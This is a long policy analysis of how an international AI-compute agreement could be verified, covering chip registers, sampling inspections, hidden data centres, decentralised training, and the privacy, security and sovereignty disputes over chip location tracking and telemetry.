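Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared work into two tasks. The verifier has to account for the use of known data centers and establish that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Readings and inspections can help with known sites, but the verifier has to search for hidden ones.

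### Searching for hidden sites

*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime. It combines tracking, verification and enforcement in three tasks:

- *Preventing violations at monitored sites.* Inspectors, cameras, and power and network measurements show what the chips are doing, and a verifier can repeat some of the declared work. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the site's power cut off.
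- *Keeping new chips under control.* Governments track each chip from the factory to a monitored site. If tracking fails, they can halt production, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them.
- *Finding hidden chips.* Governments search for existing capacity using satellites, electricity records, sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence.

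Only the search for hidden chips has no fallback, because nobody can cut the power to a site they don't know about. It also becomes harder as sites get smaller:

| Size, H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Data centers worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between the other two rows |
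| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

*How to Catch a GPU* cites a satellite-image classifier that recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, so 10,000 H100-equivalents is only a rough minimum size for identifying a data center from satellite images.

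Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 32,500 chips would draw about 42 megawatts, so satellites should find them if they were in one unconcealed building. A developer could stay near the limit of detection by using 10,000 chips for 293 days.

Concealment makes the problem much worse. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Electricity records might not reveal such a site. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power a large site covertly.

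Ownership records don't yet close this gap. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a clearly identified owner, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of its size, but it is about 30 times what the 90-day run needs.

### Checking a sample of registered chips

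Once chips are in a register, a verifier doesn't have to inspect them all. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to detect a forbidden run from a sample. Later verification proposals have drawn on this design, which works as follows:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware copies the part of a model's weights that is in the chip's memory. The operator stores the copy, and the firmware records a hash of it.
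2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including its settings, the order of its data and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register. They confirm each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer provides the training record that matches each hash. A computing cluster that both sides trust repeats selected parts of the run to check that they produce the copied weights.

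The copies have to be made at random moments because an operator who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand. Checking the training records is the least developed step. Researchers have fooled earlier methods with false records, and Shavit leaves a secure method to future work.

Sampling is efficient because a single incriminating chip is enough to expose the run. If *V* of the *N* registered chips took part and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is about:

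**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − V/N)ⁿ**

If 30,000 of the 1,000,000 chips in a register took part in a forbidden run, each check has a 97% chance of picking a chip that did not. The chance that 99 checks all miss is 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%, so 99 checks detect the run with about 95% probability.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips involved. For a 95% chance of detection, it is roughly three times the total number of chips divided by the number involved. Detecting a run on 3,000 of a million chips would take about 1,000 checks, and detecting 32,500 H100s among 20.2 million would take about 1,860.

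Shavit's full formula also allows for chips that took part but happened not to save a copy:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − (V/N) × (1 − e^(−fT)))ⁿ**

Here *f* is the average number of copies per day and *T* is the number of days the chip worked on the run. With one copy every ten days, a chip used for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one. This raises the number of checks in the example from 99 to 104.

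A copy of the model's weights saved before the run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees the stated chance of detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. A verifier who wants the guarantee to apply at 10²⁶ FLOP has to look for runs above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer. If inspectors make 99 checks a month, they have a 95.1% chance of detecting a run that uses 30,000 chips for one month and a 94.9% chance of detecting one that uses 10,000 chips for three months. Each month's sample is less likely to include a chip from the smaller run, but inspectors take three samples. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help the developer either.

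### What the sampling formula assumes

The formula works only if the operator can't predict or influence which chips inspectors will choose. An operator who knew the choice in advance could keep forbidden work off those chips. Inspecting the most convenient building each month would create the same problem.

The register also has to be complete. If all 30,000 chips in a forbidden run are missing from it, inspectors have no chance of detecting the run, even if they check every registered chip. If 10,000 of the 30,000 are registered, inspectors who make 99 checks have only a 63% chance of finding the run.

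Several owners could also collude. Suppose 100 companies have 100,000 chips each, and each contributes 300 to one run. Ninety-nine checks at a single company would have only a 26% chance of finding the run. Shavit suggests that an international verifier treat all the companies as one owner. About 1,000 checks across the 10 million chips, or ten per company, would restore the 95% chance.

Building the register is easiest for new chips. Shavit proposes tracking them from the factory through packaging to the final owner, and making the last recorded holder responsible for any that disappear. Random inspections would also check the register, because an owner who had secretly sold a chip couldn't show it to the inspectors.

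Older chips are a harder problem, since governments may be unable to find them or add the necessary security features. Their combined capacity sets the smallest run a verifier can rule out. If 300,000 untraceable H100s could work together for 90 days, they could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, and a verifier could not reliably promise to detect smaller runs.

The inspectorate could be fairly small. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed a world stock equal to about 30 million H100s. The stock estimated for November 2026 is equal to 37 to 60 million, which would require roughly 290 to 460 inspectors. These figures cover checking registered chips but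 not searching for hidden ones.

### Moving chips into monitored data centers

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that the feasibility of restraining AI development depends on gathering chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor. This would reduce the number of sites to visit and simplify enforcement. Once every large cluster has to be in a monitored data center, a large cluster anywhere else is itself a violation. Inspectors who found 5,000 accelerators in an undeclared warehouse wouldn't have to prove what the chips had been computing.

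Barnett considers this feasible at present because relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. But the number of chips elsewhere can grow even if their share doesn't. One percent of the world's stock was about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and would be 600,000 if the stock grew to 60 million. Barnett warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is rising quickly, and that wide distribution might be effectively impossible to reverse. Chips that a state had hidden would be easier to recover if its government later chose to cooperate.

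To slow the spread of AI chips, Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. New chips would also have location checks that owners couldn't switch off. The cloud policy would keep chips in fewer places but make small companies and universities more dependent on large cloud companies.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. The estimate of 32,500 applies to only one limit and one duration. More fundamentally, Barnett argues that nobody can predict how much computation a dangerous model will need.

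### Efficiency gains

As training methods improve, a developer would need to hide fewer chips to train the same model secretly. Barnett cites a range of yearly efficiency gains from threefold to 60-fold. At threefold, a model that takes 32,500 H100s for 90 days today would take about 10,800 next year and 3,600 the year after. At 60-fold, it would take about 540 after one year.

After about 13 months or three and a half months, depending on the rate, the run would fall below the 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably find. An agreement could gain time by restricting research into more efficient training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that a strict agreement would slow software progress to 50% a year, in which case the same decline would take almost three years. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary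 for any restraint lasting more than a few months.

How much this matters depends on which models an agreement is meant to prevent. Shavit notes that the models of greatest concern may be those near the frontier, which may continue to need very large runs. If so, a small sample would still be enough to detect them. If the concern is instead a particular capability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, the required coverage rises every year.

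### Decentralised training

Decentralised training divides one run among separate sites that communicate over ordinary internet connections. If it works well enough, the largest unmonitored group could include every unmonitored chip that one developer can connect, rather than only the chips in the largest hidden building. The required coverage would then move back towards the percentages in the first table.

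Rahman modelled this possibility and concluded that developers could exceed thresholds of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP using clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, though at a higher cost than in one data center. The evidence is much stronger at the bottom of that range. The largest published run using the low-communication methods he modelled took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about half of the strictest proposed limit and one two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many. He also assumed that the developer had enough good training data and could keep the operation secret for up to two years.

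Ansari likewise finds it unclear whether decentralised training can keep up with the frontier, but warns that frontier training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade. Ansari considers Mueller's argument the strongest sceptical position. Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. That conclusion seems too strong while large runs still depend on specialised accelerators, which governments can count without controlling every computer. It would be more convincing if developers could train dangerous models on consumer hardware.

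Decentralised training is also less efficient, which helps the verifier. If it wasted two thirds of the computation, the 90-day run would need 97,500 H100s instead of 32,500, and the required coverage would fall from 99.84% to 99.52%. Scattering the chips would defeat a search for large buildings, but a random sample from a complete register would work just as well as before, because a chip's chance of selection doesn't depend on which building it is in.

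Rahman therefore considers chip registries among the most effective countermeasures, along with whistleblower programmes and traditional intelligence. He also recommends limits on the computing power and memory of unregistered clusters. Limiting memory restricts the size of the model a small site can train. Barnett adds that governments could lower the maximum size of an unregistered cluster, but they would then have to monitor many more owners.

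Developers could divide a training run without hidden chips by splitting it among several cloud companies, much as a tenant could avoid the US remote-access rule. Kryś and colleagues warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that this would be hard to detect unless the companies shared information.

### What each purpose needs

Partial coverage is most useful for export control, because smugglers usually have to succeed repeatedly. If officials monitored a random 10% of shipments and always noticed when a monitored one disappeared, they would have an 88% chance of detecting at least one of 20 diverted shipments. This works only if smugglers can't tell which shipments are monitored, so voluntary enrolment isn't enough.

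A domestic compute threshold needs high coverage of large operators but can leave out many small ones. An operator with fewer than about 8,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performance can't reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. A regulator could therefore begin with the largest companies, if it could also identify tenants who combined capacity from several smaller ones. Epoch AI found that five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, which suggests that a few agreements could cover most of it. The remaining 29% is enough for about 180 of the 90-day runs, but a domestic regulator doesn't depend on telemetry alone.

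A treaty between rivals is the most demanding case because a single undetected run could defeat its purpose.

| Purpose | Coverage needed | Effect of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Even 10% can deter smuggling if the choice is random and secret | Some diverted chips escape detection |
| Domestic compute threshold | Nearly all large operators, with tenants matched across companies | The regulator has to rely on documents, penalties and whistleblowers |
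| Treaty between rivals | A near-complete register, with no unmonitored group large enough for a forbidden run | One group could carry out the entire violation |

Negotiators could also work backwards from the coverage they can achieve. If the parties could rule out only hidden groups larger than 100,000 H100-equivalents, the lowest limit they could verify would be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a 90-day run and about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a year-long run. They could still agree on a lower limit, but they would have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence to detect the smaller runs.

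## Privacy, security and sovereignty objections

Coverage on that scale would require many companies and governments to accept monitoring that they have reasons to refuse. Most of the public dispute is about tracking chips' locations. Reporting their activity would raise some of the same objections and a few much stronger ones.

### What a rival could learn

In 2025, some technology policy experts criticised even a location requirement, saying it would raise major privacy concerns among customers and could lead to more intrusive controls on the chip (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). But a location check by itself discloses little. Transformer notes that timing a chip's responses doesn't reveal its exact position or the data it processes. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that such checks are accurate to about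 20 miles at best.

Activity readings disclose much more, even when the host takes them only once a second. Suppose a competitor obtains a cloud company's readings and sees 50,000 H100s run together for 91 days at 40% of their peak. The run used about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight, so the competitor would guess that the model has about 1.1 trillion weights. If the developer used 100 tokens per weight, the model has about half a trillion. Even a rough guess could be valuable months before the model's release.

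The competitor would also see when the run started, how often it stopped and when it ended. Readings from chips that serve customers show busy hours and spare capacity, which a large customer could use in price negotiations.

None of these counters contains prompts, code or model weights, so Rahman and Tajdari call their nine NVML counters "privacy-preserving". That term describes what the counters record, but the readings may still reveal private information. Rahman and Tajdari's own classifier infers whether a chip is training, which an operator may want to keep secret. They also report that *Wave*, which uses 24 counters that record more detail, identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. These results measure only part of the leakage, and a full test would give an attacker the readings and record how often the attacker could identify the model, its size or the customer.

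Fast physical traces are far more dangerous. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. In one, from 2022, Maia and colleagues worked out a network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp clamp their own probe around the same kind of cable, so a verifier's equipment could collect much the same signal as an attacker's.

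Two studies reconstructed users' text from models with a "mixture of experts" design. Such a model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the choice depends on the text, so a record of the choices can reveal the words. This attack would not work on slow counters that report one-second averages, because each average blends the choices for many tokens.

More detailed readings generally improve classification but reduce secrecy, and the gain in accuracy varies. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, increasing the rate from one power reading a second to two greatly improved detection. Gargiulo and Kulp started with far more frequent readings and lost little accuracy when they discarded most of them. A verifier could therefore give up most of the high-frequency detail with little loss of accuracy.

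The slower recordings may still reveal a model's structure, which researchers could test by trying the known attacks on them. Gargiulo and Kulp have published all 1,610 of their recordings, so a simple first test would be to check whether the slower versions still show which of the 17 models was running.

### Reports that reveal less

The verifier could run the classifier at the data center and receive only the result. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier needs just 30 numbers from each five-second recording, which contains 50 million readings. Equipment on site could calculate those numbers and delete the recording. This would reduce the data much less with the NVML counters, because Rahman and Tajdari calculate 166 features from the 270 readings in a 30-second window. Anyone who received those features would have much of the original information, so only the classifier's result should leave the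 site.

Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms from the classifier to catch every training run, while a cloud company would want fewer. The parties would still have to agree on one sensitivity setting, and the attestation would have to cover it.

False alarms also weaken the privacy protection. If the verifier could open the detailed readings after every alarm, it could do so about 88 times a day for a chip that runs only inference, at the study's error rate. A better rule would let the verifier open the readings only when many chips set off alarms together and the operator's ordinary records don't explain why.

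| Remedy | What it hides | What the verifier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Power, memory use and other details of the work | The ability to apply a better classifier later |
| Signed total for each run | The pattern of work within the run | Evidence that separates training from inference |
| Hourly averages | Short bursts and the rhythm of training steps | Most of the evidence for classification |
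| A delay of 30 days | The current schedule and spare capacity | A month of warning |
| Neutral recipient | The readings, from competitors and the chip vendor | Direct control of the evidence |

If the operator withholds detailed readings from the verifier, it can store them and send the verifier a hash of them each day. Inspectors who later open the readings can then check that the operator hasn't changed them since. Delayed reporting is tolerable for long runs. With a 30-day delay, the verifier would receive the first day's readings from a 90-day run on day 31 and still have 59 days to respond.

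Combining the readings of all the chips at a site into one total would protect small tenants by hiding their individual workloads. It would not protect a developer that occupies a whole site, as OpenAI does at Oracle's data center in Abilene. Verifiers most need readings from such sites, so the developers there would depend on the other remedies.

Who receives the data matters even for a location audit, because the standard Fleet Intelligence agent also sends a neocloud's activity readings to Nvidia, which runs its own cloud service. In December 2025, Nvidia described the readings as "customer managed and customizable", so a version that sends only identity and location should be possible. It would give auditors what they need without showing Nvidia how busy its customers are. It is unclear whether Nvidia would accept such a version from the neoclouds that must now use the tool.

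### Data protection and trade secrets

Data-protection law covers only some chip telemetry. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable living people, which normally excludes the power draw of a company's GPU. Power data can become personal data if the record also contains an engineer's login name or if an individual is renting the chip. An IP address can also be personal data if the recipient can lawfully find out who was using it, but a server's address usually identifies only a company.

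The customer records needed for the remote-access rule raise a bigger problem, because they may name the people who own a company. Under the GDPR, an EU operator needs a legal ground to send those names to a US agency. A legal duty counts only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so a duty under US law isn't enough by itself. The operator would have to find another ground and satisfy the rules on sending data abroad. Leaving people's names out of routine reports would avoid most of these problems.

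Other countries restrict such transfers for reasons of national security. China's Data Security Law, for example, prohibits organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the Department of Commerce to explain how its regulations can apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and to allow flexibility where those laws require it. One option would be to keep the detailed records in the country and send only the result of each check abroad.

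Trade-secret law is the better fit for run schedules, cluster sizes and customer demand. In both the EU and the US, it protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Its purpose here would be to limit what the recipient does with the report, since it doesn't excuse a company from a reporting duty.

That protection depends on who receives the information. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority, and the EU's AI Act requires regulators to keep it confidential. Nvidia's employees are not federal employees, so a neocloud would have to rely on its contract with Nvidia and on general trade-secret law. A court order would do little against a rival state that had already learned the secret. Under a treaty, it would be safer to keep the sensitive readings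 on site.

### A new target

A compulsory reporting system would give attackers a new target. *Chips Security Act gains industry support*, a post on Muffett's personal blog, warns that the act would allow supply-chain attacks and attacks like Salt Typhoon. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker alters a vendor's software before customers install it. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign, broke into US telephone companies and reportedly gave Chinese intelligence access to the systems those companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps for the authorities.

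The comparison with wiretaps exaggerates what an attacker could get from telemetry, because a wiretap system carries conversations and the chip's counters carry no content. But an attacker who obtained a complete register would learn which companies hold the most chips, and where. Epoch AI's public catalogue already gives the locations of data centers with about 15% of the world's chips, so the register would mainly add risk for smaller and more secret sites, whose addresses it may contain. The timed answers would only place a chip within 20 miles, which is too imprecise to find one building.

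Governments could reduce this risk by dividing the information. The landmark servers could identify each chip only by a code, while a separate body kept the list matching codes to owners and addresses. That body would look up a code only after a failed check. An attacker would have to break into both systems to get a complete and current map.

The agent could also give an attacker a way in. The genuine agent is read-only, but an altered version might not be. In 2020, Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into an update for SolarWinds' network-monitoring software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 12,500 servers if each has eight.

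Publishing the agent's source code helps only if customers can confirm that the program they install comes from that code. The usual method is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the code and get an identical program. Operators could also give the agent minimal permissions and test updates on a few machines first.

Attackers who controlled the operator's machines could even use the reports to steal a model by disguising its weights as readings. If 100,000 chips reported the nine NVML counters, they would send 310 gigabytes a day, enough to carry out a two-terabyte model in under a week. If the reports instead contained only a yes-or-no verdict for each chip every 30 seconds, they would total 36 megabytes a day, and the same theft would take about 150 years. The attackers would also need access to the reports outside the site. If the chips signed their readings, which a verifier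 would want anyway to prevent forgery, the verifier would notice any false values the attackers inserted.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia's best-known objection is to backdoors, which the Taipei Times (2025) defines as hidden ways around a product's normal security controls. In August 2025 Nvidia said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", arguing that a hidden way in for one government is a vulnerability that others could find and use.

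That is a good argument against secret access, but it doesn't apply to an agent whose code customers can read. Transformer similarly points out that timed answers require neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. TRT World reports that security specialists believe engineers can build location verification without compromising the chip or customers' confidentiality.

A kill switch would be dangerous even if everyone knew about it. The three mechanisms in this dispute give an attacker very different powers:

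| Mechanism | What it does | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only agent | Sends readings | Learn which chips a company has and how busy they are, or enter its servers through an altered agent |
| Operating licence | Lets the chip run only while its licence is valid | Stop chips by blocking renewals, or run smuggled chips with forged licences |
| Remote off switch | Stops the chip on command | Shut down many data centers at once |

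Renewing operating licences early makes chips less vulnerable to failures of the licensing server. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and the expiry dates are evenly spread. A three-day server failure would stop 10% of chips if they try to renew only on the last day, but none if they start trying a week before expiry.

The remaining worry is that a read-only requirement will lead to one with more control. Some evidence supports this. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted operating licences as well as tracking, and according to Infobae he plans to propose them next year. Fleet Intelligence also went from optional to required for some customers within a year.

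But that change made the same software compulsory without adding new capabilities. Using it to control chips as well as take readings from them would require new firmware and probably a new law. Congress could reduce the worry further by prohibiting remote shutdown through the reporting system. The June version of the Chip Security Act doesn't include that prohibition.

### Reports to a foreign power

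In late July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to discuss US plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in its H20 chip, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). TRT World reports that China's internet regulator asked whether such features could give the US backdoor access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denied it.

China's regulator had some reason to ask whether the H20 had a backdoor, because the White House's AI Action Plan, published that month, had proposed using location features on advanced chips. Days after the summons, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said officials were discussing software or physical changes to the chips. Neither these plans nor Nvidia's denial settles whether the H20 had a backdoor. To find out, China would need to examine the chip and its firmware independently, and even then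 it could miss a well-hidden flaw.

Technical assurances can't resolve the whole dispute. When the US announced its remote-access rule in November 2026, China's foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports. The rule doesn't require any readings from chips. China objected to the US regulating China's trade with other countries, and more private telemetry wouldn't address that.

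Countries friendly to the US may have milder versions of the same concern. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Nvidia, warned Congress in September 2025 that Chinese chipmakers could advertise their products as "tracking-free", forcing buyers to choose between faster US chips and Chinese ones that seemed more private (ITI, 2025). Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that the act would raise doubts about the reliability of US technology, and recommends giving BIS more money and staff instead.

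For now, few buyers could switch to Chinese chips. At the end of 2025, owners outside China, excluding the seven large US companies, had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's entire output that year was about 0.5 million, or about 15% of that stock, and Chinese companies wanted those chips too. Transformer describes Chinese chips as far behind in quality. More buyers could switch if China's production grows, and each one that did would reduce coverage, because a US reporting rule for Nvidia chips wouldn't apply to Huawei's.

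Changing who receives the reports could make them more acceptable. A host country could run the landmark servers and the register itself, and tell BIS only which chips had failed a check. Malaysia, for instance, would not have to give a US agency a full list of its data centers. But a government willing to tolerate smuggling could report that every chip had passed. BIS could guard against this by asking to see a random sample of the chips.

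An international body would be better placed to serve several countries, but they would have to agree on its powers and pay for it. Anyone can inspect the Fleet Intelligence agent, but monitoring would still depend on Nvidia, which controls the chip's firmware and attestation keys. An open guarantee processor such as FlexHEG would reduce that dependence, though it is still years from use.

The weight of the objection depends on whether reporting is a condition of sale or part of a treaty. The US can require reporting from buyers of its chips, and those that dislike the condition can buy elsewhere if they can find another supplier. A treaty between rivals would need reporting in both directions, because neither side would accept an arrangement in which only the other received reports. The US would have to let China or a neutral body check American data centers on the same terms. The Chip Security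 Act offers no such exchange because it doesn't apply to chips inside the US.

### Feasibility and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, has led the argument that the technology isn't ready. In a statement on 3 March 2026, SIA (2026) rejected mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It added that rushing to require complex and costly features could damage global trust in US chips.

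In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had already asked Congress for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any mandate, Transformer reports. The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply, but major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Supporters replied that no redesign was necessary. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute said Nvidia's own documents showed that its chips already contained the necessary key, and IAPS estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months.

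The CAIS Action Fund points out that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and that prototypes already work on H100s. It also objects to the trade groups' demand that the technology be proven at a global scale before Congress acts, arguing that nobody will deploy it globally without a requirement.

Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could comply, which supports this side. However, Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster sponsors the bill. Infobae reports that he hadn't asked why the company didn't adopt tracking voluntarily if it could.

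A former congressional staffer described Nvidia as the biggest opponent of the Chip Security Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*. This is consistent with Foster's account, because a company can oppose a rule it is able to follow. As recently as October 2026, Nvidia dismissed the known diversion of chips as a "drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already had.

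Nvidia's later actions are stronger evidence than either account. It has told neoclouds outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, and on 3 December Huang told the Senate that the company was offering the tool to detect and prevent smuggling, as TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını* reports. Location verification is hard to call infeasible when the largest vendor requires it of its customers. The verification may still be unreliable, and Nvidia's requirement is narrower than a law that could apply to every exported AI chip.

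Six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology support the bill. In a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, they argued that better verification would bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). One of them, GeoComply, already checks users' locations for companies such as Amazon Prime Video and the BBC.

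If the bill became law, these companies could sell more services, and the chip vendors could face higher costs and lose sales. Both sides' predictions could be right for different buyers. A Malaysian cloud company waiting for a US licence might welcome tracking that shortened the wait, while a government worried about US influence might prefer another supplier.

The June version of the bill meets part of the industry's objection because it requires a study first and accepts audits or company statements instead of signals from the chip. Cost is a weak objection to timed answers, since the landmark servers would cost an estimated $25 to $125 per chip a year for 100,000 chips.

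No one yet knows how often lawful chips would fail the check. If exporters had to check a million chips every week and 0.1% failed for innocent reasons, explaining the 1,000 weekly failures would take 100 investigators, each handling ten cases a week. Waiting a few days for network repairs would remove many of these cases, but BIS already has too few staff to follow up much of the smuggling it knows about.

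A trial could measure the failure rate without a global mandate. If 3,000 independent checks of lawful chips produced no failures, the true rate would almost certainly be below 0.1%. Checks at one site are not independent, because a single network fault can affect every chip there, so the trial would need many sites in different countries. Nvidia already has more than 100,000 GPUs enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, and it could provide data on much of this dispute by publishing how often they fail a location check and why.
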